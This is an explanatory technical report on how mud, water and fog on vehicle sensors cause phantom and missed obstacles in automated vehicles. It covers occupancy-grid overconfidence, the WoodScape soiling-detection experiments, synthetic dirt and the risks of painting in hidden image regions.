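# Obscured sensors and perception errors in autonomous vehicles

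## How an automated vehicle sees, and how an obscured sensor misleads it

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. The software relies on measurements that sensors around the vehicle's body take many times a second. The main sensors are cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar (which uses radio waves). A part of the software called the perception system uses these measurements to estimate which objects and how much free space surround the vehicle, and the software drives based on that estimate. Mud, water, snow, dust, fog and low sun can all make the estimate wrong. Engineers call dirt, water, ice or other matter on a sensor's outer surface soiling. Obscuration is a broader term for anything on the sensor or in the air that blocks or distorts its view.

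Human drivers have trouble with weather as well. *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* (Neumeister and Pape, 2019), a study for the US Federal Highway Administration, cites agency statistics that relate more than one in five crashes a year to weather. But a driver can see when the windscreen is muddy. A camera sends images in the same format and at the same rate whether its lens is clean or dirty, and the software processes them in the same way unless its designers have added degradation detection, a function that checks the quality of the view.

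### What each sensor measures

A camera's lens focuses light on a chip of light-sensitive pixels under a mosaic of colour filters, and an image processor turns the raw values into a picture. The picture shows the colour of a traffic light and the lettering on a sign, but it doesn't record distances. Software has to estimate those from geometry, for instance by comparing two viewpoints or by assuming that the road is flat and that things stand on it. If dirt on the glass in front of the lens causes a dark blot low in the image, software that assumes a flat road places the blot some metres ahead of the bumper.

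Lidar fires laser pulses and, in its most common form, times their echoes. If a pulse returns after time *t*, the surface that reflected it is at distance *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. An echo from 30 metres away takes a fifth of a microsecond. Many thousands of such points form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings that doesn't depend on daylight. Fog weakens the light in both directions, multiplying the strength of an echo from distance *r* by exp(−2*σr*), where *σ* measures how thick the fog is. Where a person can see for about 100 metres, an echo from 50 metres returns at roughly 2% of its clear-air strength. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of how outward-facing sensors go wrong, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) use this formula to grade simulated fog, but they don't offer it as a model of what a real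 lidar would detect. Dirt on the lidar's window blocks the beam in that direction.

Radar transmits radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and derives range, speed and angle from their reflections. The wavelength is about four millimetres, far larger than a fog droplet, so radar keeps working in fog that defeats cameras and lidar. Its picture is coarser than lidar's, however. On the test vehicle behind Boreas, a public driving dataset, the lidar separates directions 0.2 degrees apart and the radar 0.9 degrees, which at 100 metres is about 35 centimetres and 1.6 metres. Radar's weaknesses, according to Possenti and colleagues, also include contamination on the radome (the cover over the antenna), which weakens the signal, and multipath reflection, in which a wave bounces off a wall or barrier on its way and produces a "ghost" target where nothing stands.

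### From measurement to driving decision

A detector, today usually a neural network, then searches each image or point cloud for patterns that resemble vehicles, people or debris and scores each candidate. Sensor fusion combines the candidates from several sensors into one estimate. The robotaxi company Waymo (2021) describes how lidar in an earlier generation of its system could help establish that a stop sign detected by a camera was a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus. Lidar can reveal the reflection because there is flat, solid glass where the camera image shows a sign at some depth.

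Many systems record the result in an occupancy grid, a map that divides the ground around the vehicle into cells and gives each a probability of being blocked. The planner, the software that chooses a path, predicts how other road users will move and looks for a route through cells with a low probability. It has no information about mud on a sensor. It receives any resulting error as a probability in a cell, in the same format as the correct values, so it is working as designed when it brakes in response.

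### The threshold trade-off

Two kinds of mistake can occur at the detection stage. A false positive, or phantom obstacle, is a reported object that does not exist or that the vehicle could safely ignore. A false negative, or missed obstacle, is a real object that the perception system does not report. The detector gives each candidate a continuous score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a candidate counts as an object. Lowering the threshold picks up more faint but real obstacles, along with more shadows and puddles, while raising it removes the shadows but also some pedestrians. *Bayesian Learning of Occupancy Grids* (Robbiano, Chong and colleagues, 2019), which builds its grids from thresholded sensor output, therefore evaluates a method by its false alarm rate and its missed detection rate together, because either is easy to improve at the expense of the other.

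A ROC curve is the usual way to show this trade-off. It plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold changes. Soboleva and Shipitko (2021), in *Raindrops on Windshield*, drew such curves for a program that looks for drops on a vehicle's camera or windscreen. They varied one threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05. On sequences of ten images, the area under the curve was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. On sequences of 100 images it was 1.0, but they had only ten such sequences and warn against reading that as perfection. Programs that detect a degraded sensor also have a threshold and can make both kinds of error. In this one, a false positive is a clean lens reported as wet, and a false negative is a wet lens reported as clean.

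Changing the detection threshold moves the system along a curve that trades missed obstacles against false alarms. Mud on the lens lowers the whole curve because it makes real obstacles fainter and adds shapes that resemble obstacles. Adjusting the threshold can't recover the detail that the mud blocks.

A second sensor helps, up to a point. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two sensors each miss 1% of obstacles and raise a false alarm on 1% of clear roads, and that their errors are independent. A vehicle that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses 0.01% of obstacles and brakes on about 2% of clear roads. A vehicle that brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle misses about 2% of obstacles and brakes on 0.01% of clear roads. These figures no longer hold when a truck throws slush over the whole front of the car, because the sensors' errors are then not independent.

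### What an alarm is worth when the lens is dirty

Here is the same problem in a single camera, again with invented numbers. Suppose that obstacles block 1 road in 1,000 and that the detector catches 99% of them. With a clean lens it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of clear roads. With mud on the lens it does so on 20%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is right:

$$P(\text{blocked}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.99\times 0.001}{0.99\times 0.001+f\times 0.999}$$

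where *f* is the false alarm rate. Counting over a million roads makes the result easier to follow.

| Over 1,000,000 roads | Clean lens | Muddy lens |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked roads | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct alarms | 990 | 990 |
| False alarms | 999 | 199,800 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 49.8% | 0.49% |

In this example, an alarm is correct about half the time when the lens is clean, which is ample reason to brake, but only about once in 200 times when the lens is muddy. The detector is no worse at detecting blocked roads. The additional false alarms alone make each alarm about 100 times less likely to be correct. A vehicle that cannot detect sensor degradation treats alarms from a muddy lens as if they were as reliable as those from a clean one.

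Using an average level of trust in alarms does not help much. If the lens is muddy 1% of the time and the software cannot detect when, the correct trust in an alarm is about 25%, which is far too low for a clean lens and far too high for a muddy one. But an alarm also gives some information about the lens. Alarms are about 100 times as common with mud as without, so a single alarm raises the probability of mud from 1% to about 50%. Software could therefore justifiably treat a sudden run of obstacles as a possible sign of a dirty sensor, but not if it is designed only to locate obstacles.

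The absence of an alarm becomes less reliable too. With the clean lens, when the detector raises no alarm, the chance that the road is blocked is about 1 in 100,000. If the mud also hides obstacles, so that the detector catches 60% of them instead of 99%, that chance rises to about 1 in 2,000.

### How repetition adds false certainty

A vehicle does not have to act on a single frame, and averaging over many frames is the standard defence against random noise. The occupancy grid does this with Bayes' rule. As *OHM* (2022), a paper on building such maps quickly on graphics processors, sets out, a sensor return that falls inside a cell raises the cell's probability of being occupied, and a ray that passes through the cell on its way to something further off lowers it. Programmers usually store the probability *p* as log-odds, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), because the update then becomes an addition. In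 the form that Agha-mohammadi, Heiden and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-rich grid mapping*, give for a single cell:

$$l_k = l_{k-1} + l_{\text{reading}} - l_{\text{prior}}$$

The new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus those of the latest reading, minus those the cell had before any reading. A cell that starts at a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero. Each reading of 0.7 adds log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Five of them add up to 4.24, which is a probability of 0.986. At 25 frames a second, moderately confident readings therefore produce near-certainty in a fifth of a second. Ten readings give 0.9998.

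The sum is right if each reading is independent evidence. If one patch of dirt on the lens causes all five readings, the last four add no information, and the probability should have stayed at 0.7.

Robotics researchers have long known that the independence assumption is false. Agha-mohammadi and colleagues call it "incorrect" in their own derivation, and point out that it would hold if the calculation considered the whole map at once instead of one cell at a time. But mud on a sensor would still produce correlated errors in successive frames, even with a perfect map of the road, because their common cause is on the car. Two of their other criticisms of the standard method do apply to dirty sensors. First, engineers hand-tune the rule that converts a reading into a probability for a given sensor and environment, presumably with a clean sensor. Second, each cell stores only one number, so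 it can't also record how reliable that number is.

The method mostly works. *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* (2012) observes that with laser data, the many accurate readings quickly outweigh the faulty assumption, but noisy sonar data exposes it. Whole walls were missing from the sonar map because the software interpreted signals that never returned directly to the sensor as free space. For the purposes of this report, a lidar behind a dirty window is comparable to the sonar.

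Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein (2020), in *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping*, found the repetition problem in neural networks that fill in a map from sparse radar data. Successive predictions contained mostly the same information, which "accumulates and leads to wrong convergence". They therefore discount each new prediction according to how much new information it adds to the map. They also cap the certainty that the network alone can give a cell, so that only a direct geometric measurement can raise it further. They did not test this on dirty sensors, but a cap of this kind would prevent a muddy camera from making the map nearly certain on its own.

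Their grid also gives each cell three quantities instead of one: evidence for free (*m_f*), evidence for occupied (*m_o*) and an unknown remainder (*m_u*), which sum to 1. An ordinary grid stores only a single probability, *m_o* + *m_u*/2, so it gives 0.5 both to a cell with no evidence (*m_u* = 1) and to a cell with strong evidence both ways (*m_f* = *m_o* = 0.5). This distinction matters for a vehicle with a blocked sensor, because it should respond differently when it has no view of a spot than when its sensors disagree about it.

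### A patch that travels with the car

Dirt on a camera lens can be distinguished from the scene by its lack of motion. As a car drives forward, stationary objects move outward from the vanishing point in the image, while a spot on the lens stays in place. Dirt is also out of focus, so it appears as a diffuse, half-transparent patch that leaves some of the background's texture visible, as *Let's See Clearly* (2021) describes.

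Walter and Zobel's patent for a windscreen camera, *Method for Identifying Soiling on a Transparent Screen* (2012), uses the expected motion of lane markings to detect dirt. The software predicts the line along which a marking should move through the image and sets measuring windows along it. Each region has a counter that rises when an expected marking fails to appear and returns to zero when one appears. If the counter passes a limit, the software classes the region as soiled. Soboleva and Shipitko average the sharpness of edges at each pixel over a sequence of frames, since a region that stays blurred while everything around it changes is probably a drop. An older method looks for pixels that stay the same from frame to frame, but on straight roads it mistakes distant objects for dirt because they hardly move in the image. To compare the two methods fairly, Soboleva and Shipitko used 20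 sequences from turns, where theirs scored 0.92 and the older one 0.87. Researchers have since published larger sets of labelled images for training neural networks to detect soiling.

Soboleva and Shipitko consider it potentially dangerous for a vehicle's software to paint the drop out of the image, because nobody can fully know what the algorithm will put in its place.

If the perception system fails to recognise the patch as dirt, it treats the patch as an object. Because the patch stays in the same place in the image, the object seems to travel with the car at a fixed distance ahead of the bumper. This is a good but not conclusive sign of dirt, since a real car ahead moving at the same speed also keeps a fixed distance. The car's movement gives some protection against false readings on the grid. At 36 kilometres an hour and 25 frames a second, the car advances 40 centimetres between frames,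 so the false reading keeps landing on new cells, and the car soon drives over the old ones.

When the car stops, perhaps because of the patch, the dirt and the road are equally still in the camera's view. Walter and Zobel's method needs relative motion between the camera and at least one object in view. Passing traffic can provide it, but on an empty street there is none. Meanwhile, the false readings fall on the same cells in every frame, so the log-odds of an obstacle there keep rising. Unless the software has kept a record of how the patch behaved while the car was moving, it loses its best evidence of the dirt just when its evidence for the obstacle grows fastest.

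### Four outcomes

An obscured sensor can leave a vehicle in any of four situations.

| Outcome | Actual state | What the perception system reports | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom obstacle | The road is clear | An object in the path | Braking, swerving or refusing to move |
| Missed obstacle | A real object is in the path | Nothing there | Driving on |
| Unnoticed loss of view | The sensor cannot see part of the scene | Normal sensing | Driving on at normal speed |
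| Recognised loss of view | The sensor cannot see part of the scene | Degraded sensing | Slowing, cleaning the sensor, stopping or asking for help |

The categories overlap. An unnoticed loss of view does no harm on an empty road, but it becomes a missed obstacle when somebody steps into the blind sector. Much depends on how the software treats missing data. If it counts a direction without lidar returns as free space, mud on the sensor window appears on the map as clear road. Marking that direction as unknown produces a recognised loss of view instead. This is the better outcome, although a vehicle that reports a loss of view at every splash will be safe but of little use.

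### Faults, performance limits and two safety standards

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), as Possenti and colleagues summarise it, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail, an error as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour as a result of a fault. For example, a dying laser diode in a lidar is a fault, the missing points in its data are an error, and if the vehicle can then no longer detect obstacles, that is a failure. A fault may lead to an error, and an error to a failure, so a good design interrupts this sequence early.

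Mud on a camera fits poorly under ISO 26262, which deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A muddy camera has not malfunctioned, and each of its circuits would pass its self-test. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when the equipment is free of faults. Its first example of a cause is the inability of a function to perceive the environment correctly. In its terms, weather is a triggering condition that exposes a performance limit. The two standards overlap, however, since ISO's table of scopes puts the influence of a vehicle's surroundings, including weather, under both.

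Possenti and colleagues use "fault" in a broad sense that takes in both, and sort the causes into five groups:

- Hardware faults are physical damage or ageing in the sensor, such as dead pixels or a worn scanning mechanism.
- Environmental faults come from outside: rain, fog, glare, dirt on the window, stray reflections.
- Calibration faults are errors in the sensor's alignment or settings, for example a camera that vibration has turned slightly on its mount.
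- Software faults arise in the sensor's built-in processing, before any object detection, and include lost data packets and wrong timestamps.
- Synergistic faults combine causes, as when a cracked lens lets in moisture that then condenses.

Hardware, calibration and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262, environmental faults under ISO 21448, and synergistic faults under both. The grouping is useful because different causes need different checks. Comparing sensors reveals a camera that has shifted on its mount, and checking timestamps reveals stale data. To detect dirt, a vehicle needs some measure of each sensor's health. The paper classifies faults and provides a toolkit for injecting artificial ones into recorded data, but it does not measure how often each kind occurs on the road.

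It also points out that fusion can hide a degraded sensor without revealing which one is at fault, and that fusion generally assumes sensors go wrong independently. ISO's functional-safety vocabulary uses the term "common cause failure" for when they do not, and illustrates a closely related failure with two temperature sensors that check each other. The system registers a fault if their readings differ by 5 °C or more, but if both drift the same way, the difference stays small and the check passes. Similarly, two cameras covered by the same film of road salt can have the same error and pass a check against each other.

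### Who can act on a warning

Detecting that a sensor is obscured helps only if someone or something can respond, and who that is depends on the level of automation. The usual scale, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. At level 1 the vehicle steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both, but at either level a human driver must supervise throughout and remains responsible. A driver who is watching can act on a warning at once, or even without one, because the driver's view does not depend on the obscured sensor. Neumeister and Pape tested level 2 cars in artificial rain, snow and glare and found large differences between vehicles. They conclude that drivers must avoid over-trusting the automation and be prepared to engage.

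From level 3 upwards the vehicle is an automated driving system. It does the whole driving task within its operational design domain, which is the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. At level 3 a person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over on request, so the warning has to come early. At 108 kilometres an hour, the vehicle travels 30 metres in every second that the person needs to look up and understand the road. At level 4 the system has to work without that person, and if its sensors fail it must bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself. Level 5 would do the same on any road, in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

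A level 4 vehicle may still rely on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere responds to the vehicle's requests or gives it guidance while the vehicle controls its own motion. ISO 21448 covers remote assistance wherever it can lead to a hazard. The remote person usually sees the road through the vehicle's own cameras, so anything obscuring those cameras can also obscure that person's view.

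## Mud and water on camera lenses: the WoodScape experiments

In 2019, researchers at Valeo, a French maker of car parts, released the first public collection of pictures from dirty car cameras as part of WoodScape, a set of driving images. Over the next two years they trained several neural networks to find dirt in such pictures, and measured how much dirt harms other software that uses the pictures. The networks are small by today's standards and their scores are out of date, but researchers still use the images.

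### The cameras and the labels

The WoodScape images come from a surround-view system of four one-megapixel fisheye cameras, each covering 190 degrees horizontally. Cars use such cameras mainly for parking and slow manoeuvres. Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues point out in *WoodScape* (2019) that surround-view cameras sit outside the car, while the usual forward camera sits behind the windscreen, so mud and water land directly on the surround-view lenses.

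Because natural soiling is too rare to collect efficiently, the team applied random patterns of dirt to a lens, drove for a while and repeated the process. The pictures show real dirt on real lenses, but they can't be used to estimate how often a lens gets dirty in ordinary use.

*SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) defined two classes of soiling by their effect on the image. A region is opaque if the soiling makes it impossible to tell what is behind it, and transparent if the scene looks blurred or deformed but its colours are still visible. Mud is usually opaque and water usually transparent, but a thick splash of water can be opaque. Later work added a semi-transparent class between the two.

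Annotators drew rough polygons around each patch and gave each polygon a class. This was difficult because a patch has no typical shape and its edge fades gradually. The transparent and semi-transparent classes differ by degree, and annotators did not always separate them consistently.

### SoilingNet: adding dirt to an existing network

The car's computer already runs a network that finds objects and labels the road, and Valeo wanted to detect soiling without running a second one. The network has an encoder, which turns the image into a compact grid of features, and a decoder for each task, which turns the features into an answer. SoilingNet shares the encoder and adds a small third decoder to detect soiling. It was designed for a chip that performs a trillion operations a second.

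The full collection had 76,448 images, made by taking every tenth frame of short videos. Valeo planned to publish 5,000 of them. In the simplest test, the network classified each whole image as clean or as having opaque soiling, transparent soiling or both. Trained on all four cameras, it was almost perfect, with 21 errors on 29,354 clean images. But this score probably includes images the network had trained on, because the test set had only 15,291 images, and 29,354 is exactly the number of clean images in the training and test sets combined. In another comparison in the same paper, the best version detected only 58% of soiling, with a false alarm rate of 14%.

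In a more informative second test, Uřičář and colleagues trained the network on the front and rear cameras only and then tested it on all four. It now classified 28% of the clean images as opaque. Since it had made almost no errors on clean front and rear images, nearly all of these errors must come from the side cameras, where the rate works out at about 56%. The side cameras showed the world from an angle that was not in the training data, and the network classified their clean images as mud.

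The researchers also divided the image into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and had the network identify the soiled ones. It found about 99% of the soiled tiles, but only 59% of the tiles it reported on the front camera were soiled, and 71% on the best camera. The network often mistook motion blur at high speed for transparent soiling. Valeo's cleaning system sprays warm water from a tank that needs refilling, so this many false positives would use up water on clean lenses.

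### How much of a tile is covered

These tile labels recorded which kind of soiling was present. A common simplification is to keep only the class that fills most of a tile, and Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, show how that can go wrong. They replace the single label with coverage, the fraction of a tile's pixels that belongs to each class. For a tile *t_h* pixels high and *t_w* wide, in which *n_k* pixels belong to class *k*:

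$$c_k=\frac{n_k}{t_h\,t_w},\qquad c_{\text{clean}}+c_{\text{transparent}}+c_{\text{semi}}+c_{\text{opaque}}=1$$

Their experiments cut each image into a 4 by 4 grid. If the image measures 1,280 by 800 pixels, as in SoilingNet, each tile is 320 by 200, or 64,000 pixels. One such tile might look like this:

| Class | Pixels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30,080 | 47% |
| Transparent | 3,200 | 5% |
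| Semi-transparent | 8,320 | 13% |
| Opaque | 22,400 | 35% |

Clean is the largest class, so a system that keeps only the largest class calls the tile clean and leaves the washer off. Yet 53% of the tile is soiled, and more than a third of it shows nothing at all. (Das and colleagues use these four percentages as a classifier's confidence scores. The same problem arises either way.)

TiledSoilingNet estimates the four fractions directly. Its typical error is about 0.1 per class, so its estimate of the clean share of this tile could easily be 37% or 57%. A rule that starts the washer when half a tile is soiled might or might not trigger here, but the estimate would still show that the tile is partly soiled. The method also runs in about a tenth of the time of a decoder that labels every pixel, and it tolerates rough polygons, because a sloppy outline changes the area much less than the edge.

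For comparison with older work, Das and colleagues also tested plain classification of tiles. The network correctly classified 91% of clean tiles and 89% of opaque ones, but only 58% of transparent ones. On the left camera, it classified 24% of transparent tiles correctly and labeled 37% of them opaque. In most of its mistakes, the network confused one kind of dirt with another. When tiles are sorted only into clean and soiled, the published counts imply that it missed under 1% of soiled tiles and raised a false alarm on 9% of clean ones. Clouds in a wide sky and glare from the sun often caused false alarms, since both can look like opaque dirt.

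### Synthetic dirt

Collecting and labelling soiled images is slow, and a soiled photograph has no clean twin that would show what the dirt hid. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, in *Let's Get Dirty*, a paper from 2021, therefore generated dirt artificially. Their starting point was CycleGAN, which trains one network to turn clean images into soiled ones and another to turn soiled images into clean ones. Each has to be able to undo the other's work, so the method needs no matched pairs. Their first pipeline has four steps:

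1. A CycleGAN makes a soiled version of a clean photograph, at a quarter of its width and height to save memory.
2. A second network marks where the new dirt lies.
3. A filter softens the edges of this mask, because real dirt fades out at its edges.
4. A third network enlarges the result, and the program blends the two pictures.

For each pixel, the blend is

$$\hat I=(1-m)\,I+m\,I_s$$

where *I* is the clean value, *I_s* the soiled value and *m* the mask, from 0 (no dirt) to 1 (opaque). If a bright pixel of 200 lies under dirt of brightness 50 and *m* is 0.6, the result is 110. Outside the mask the photograph doesn't change, and the mask itself serves as the label, so nobody has to draw polygons.

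This pipeline handles mud better than water. DirtyGAN, the paper's second method, is a single system that also controls the shape of the dirt. It compresses real soiling patterns into short codes, mixes two codes to make a new pattern, and then changes the picture only inside that pattern.

The researchers tested whether such images help a network find real dirt, using 2,000 real photographs.

| Training images | Score on real photographs |
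|---|---|
| 8,000 generated | 47.41% |
| 8,000 real | 73.95% |
| 8,000 real and 8,000 from flips and contrast changes | 78.20% |
| 8,000 real and 8,000 generated | 91.71% |

The paper's headline gain of 18% is the difference between the second row and the last, 17.76 percentage points. Comparing the last row with the third is fairer because both networks had 16,000 images, and the gain is still large at 13.5 points. The first row shows that synthetic dirt cannot replace real dirt, presumably because it is less varied.

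### What dirt does to the rest of the picture

The clean and soiled pairs also let researchers measure how much soiling harms semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel as road, car, person and so on. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which for one class is the area where prediction and truth agree divided by the area that either of them covers. The mean over all classes is the mIoU. Uřičář and colleagues took 10,000 images, soiled them with the first pipeline, and trained a standard network called DeepLabV3+ on the clean versions. Its mIoU was 56.6% on clean test images and 34.8% on soiled ones, a loss of more than a third.

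A network trained on soiled images scored 48.2% on soiled images and 52.1% on clean ones. Training on soiled images lowered the score on clean ones by 4.5 points. The training labels described what lay behind the dirt as well as what was visible, so the network learned to fill in the hidden areas. The paper warns that this is less reliable than a clean view and prone to overfitting. The score doesn't separate predictions for visible areas from guesses about hidden ones.

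The score also does not show how much soiling on the lens harms perception in the clean part of the image, though there are good reasons to expect some harm there. In a convolutional network, each value in a layer depends on a small block of values in the layer before, typically 3 by 3. After two layers a value depends on 5 by 5 pixels of the image, and after ten on 21 by 21. Networks also halve the resolution several times. After five halvings, neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, so one more 3 by 3 layer spans at least 96 pixels, and a few more reach across much of the image. A patch of mud therefore changes the features the network uses to judge clean road some distance away. Mud also removes context, such as a visible kerb that would make the grey strip beside it easier to recognise as road.

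Some older methods have the same weakness. Optical flow, which estimates how each point in the image moves, often assumes that neighbouring points move alike. A patch of mud doesn't move, so it can pull the estimated motion of the road around it towards zero. For these reasons, Uřičář, Uličný and colleagues warn in *Desoiling Dataset* that even a small soiled region could severely degrade performance, and that the software may be less reliable in the clean parts of the image too. They did not measure this effect, but the synthetic pairs would allow it to be measured by scoring only the clean pixels, with and without the patch.

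*Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* (2026), a study from Széchenyi István University in Hungary, tested six families of current object detectors on 7,288 simulated street images with ten levels of mud added. The smallest version of a detector generally lost the most performance, even where it had been competitive on clean images. Medium-sized versions lost much less, and the largest versions gave little further improvement.

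Performance fell as the mud spread, with an extra dip at about 12% coverage, where the random mud patterns happened to lie closer to the centre of the image. The researchers conclude that dirt near the centre does disproportionate harm. That is plausible, but it rests largely on one dip. Distant vehicles also tend to appear near the centre, so the mud may simply have covered more of them. The researchers did not count missed obstacles and phantom obstacles separately, and they leave that for later work.

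### The 2025 re-examination

In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found a problem with how Valeo had divided the 5,000 public images into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The images come in sequences of seven or eight consecutive frames from one camera, and Valeo's division put frames from the same sequence in both sets. A network could then score well on a test image because it had trained on a nearly identical one, with the same splash in the same place. The researchers made a new division that keeps sequences whole, with 4,503 images for training and 497 for testing, but they did not measure how much the old one had inflated scores.

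They also inspected the labels by hand and found three kinds of fault:

- In 685 images the annotation was plainly wrong, for example cut off partway across the picture.
- Another 519 blurred the line between transparent and semi-transparent.
- About 1,375 were inconsistent, with the same scene labelled transparent in one image and semi-transparent in another.

If these groups do not overlap, they make up about half of the public set. The original definitions were part of the cause, and Beránek and colleagues propose sharper ones. They call a region transparent if lines and structures stay intact, semi-transparent if objects look deformed but remain distinguishable, and opaque if nothing behind the dirt is visible.

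Nine common segmentation networks, trained to label soiling pixel by pixel, all did better than the 87.4% accuracy of TiledSoilingNet's tile classification. Their accuracy ranged from 91.2% to 94.0%, with FPNet the highest. Larger encoders and different training objectives made almost no difference.

The 6.6-point gap doesn't prove that labelling pixels is better than labelling tiles. Valeo had used its whole private collection, so the two figures come from different images, and the 2025 paper says that they are not directly comparable. The mix of classes also differs, with about two thirds of Valeo's test tiles clean, compared with 39% of the pixels in the public set. The 2025 paper also takes "4×4" to be the size of a tile in pixels, which would make tiles nearly as fine as segmentation, whereas Das and colleagues meant sixteen large tiles per image. The experiment shows that ordinary segmentation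 networks can learn the task from a few thousand images on a laptop-class machine.

Finally, they removed the faulty images from the training data in stages and kept the test set the same.

| Training set | Share of training pixels kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | Baseline |
| Without obvious errors | 82% | Comparable |
| Also without unclear labels | 69% | Comparable, with shorter training |
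| Also without inconsistent labels | 33% | Clearly worse for most networks |

They recommend the third set, so almost a third of the training data had added nothing measurable. They attribute the drop in the last row to the small number of images left, but the composition changed as well. The strictest set keeps half of the clean pixels but only a sixth of the semi-transparent ones, so it gives a network few hard cases to train on. Because nobody cleaned the test set, a network that labels an ambiguous splash correctly can still score lower for it.

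The faults may extend beyond the public images. The SoilingNet paper describes splitting the data to balance the classes but doesn't mention keeping images from the same recording together, so Valeo's own early scores may also be too high. Other datasets also reuse WoodScape's soiling masks. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), for example, uses them to blur regions of images from the nuScenes driving dataset. A wrong class label matters little for this purpose, but a cut-off mask produces simulated dirt with an unnaturally straight edge.

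### Clean, discount or warn

Once software detects dirt on a lens, a cleaning system can remove it. In 2019, the Desoiling paper called such systems uncommon because of their cost and maintenance. By January 2026, according to *Vehicle Self-Soiling from Exterior Cleaning Mechanisms* (2026), dedicated sensor cleaning was established practice, particularly on vehicles of level 3 and above. Researchers are still working on cheaper hardware. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) proposes using air to keep rain off the lens, and criticises ultrasonic cleaners, which shake drops off, for needing their own power supply and electronics for a single camera.

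Until the lens is clean, the software can give less weight to the soiled region. In *DRIVE Labs*, Bajpayee describes ClearSightNet, a network Nvidia built for this. It marks regions where mud, snow or pixels saturated by the sun completely block the view, and regions where rain, drops, glare or fog only reduce visibility. It also calculates what share of the image each problem affects. On Nvidia's automotive computer, it takes about a millisecond per frame. The vehicle can use the result to lower the confidence assigned to the camera's output, to prevent automated driving from starting, or to prompt the user to clean the lens.

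A simple way to lower confidence would be to scale each reading's log-odds by the clean share of its tile. In the earlier occupancy-grid example, five readings of 0.7 brought a cell to 0.986. If the tile is 47% clean, each reading adds only 0.40 to the log-odds instead of 0.85, and five of them bring the cell to 0.88. In a completely opaque tile, a reading adds nothing, and the cell's value depends on other sensors. The scaling also applies when the camera detects nothing, so a completely opaque tile can no longer clear a cell either. However, if the soiling detector mistakes a bright cloud for mud, the vehicle discards good data. And if dirt also harms results in clean tiles, discounting only the soiled tile is not enough.

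The software can also warn the driver, which the SoilingNet paper describes as the purpose of soiling detection in level 2 cars.

### Painting in the hidden scene

The remaining option is to reconstruct what the dirt hides. The rest of the software can then run as if the lens were clean, which makes this option both attractive and dangerous. Suppose again that an obstacle blocks 1 road in 1,000. A network trained to make its output resemble clean images will do best, on average, by filling the muddy area with empty road. It will be right 999 times in 1,000, and the one error will barely affect its average score. But in that one case it will erase the obstacle, and the planner will receive a sharp image of a clear road with no sign that part of it is a guess.

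Valeo's Desoiling dataset was the first serious attempt to test image restoration on real dirt on car cameras. The team fixed four cameras side by side on the boot of a car, kept one clean, and used a toothbrush and a spray to soil the other three with mud, muddy water, foam or drops. They drove around a test track at up to 20 kilometres an hour and recorded more than 40 videos of about a minute each. The clean camera's images closely approximate what each soiled camera would have recorded without the dirt. The team trained a CycleGAN on about 8,900 images to turn soiled pictures into clean ones.

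Restoration raised the IoU slightly, from 0.51 to 0.56 for road, from 0.74 to 0.77 for lane markings and from 0.87 to 0.90 for kerbs. Nobody had labelled these images, so the reference was the same segmentation network's output on the clean camera a few centimetres away. More importantly, road, lanes and kerbs are the easiest parts of a scene to guess. Uřičář and colleagues did not report how often restoration removed or added a person or a car.

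Video gave better results. A spot on the lens hides different parts of the scene as the car moves, so a program can copy the hidden part from a neighbouring frame where it was visible. In the examples, the program restored a car that a black mask had covered completely, because other frames showed it. Copying what the camera recorded is much safer than guessing from a single image. But the object must have appeared outside the spot at some point, and an onboard program cannot wait for future frames.

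That condition can fail for road users on a collision course. If both move in straight lines at constant speed, each sees the other at a constant angle. If a car is travelling at 10 metres a second and a cyclist approaches from the side at 5, the cyclist stays about 27 degrees to the side of the car's path, and so at almost the same place in the image. A patch of mud 10 degrees wide covering that place hides a bicycle 1.8 metres long until it is about 9 metres away, less than a second before the collision. Every earlier frame shows the background around the patch but not the cyclist, so a program that fills the gap from those frames will paint background.

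Evidence is mixed on whether restoring images helps detectors. *Rain Removal in Traffic Surveillance* (2018) found that rain removal improved segmentation in most sequences from fixed traffic cameras, but in one sequence even the best method cut performance by 44%. The Desoiling paper cites a 2019 benchmark in which no rain-removal method improved object detection. *Global Modeling Matters* (2025) compared newer methods on real rainy driving scenes. After two of them, the detector both missed objects and reported false ones, so restoration can cause either kind of error.

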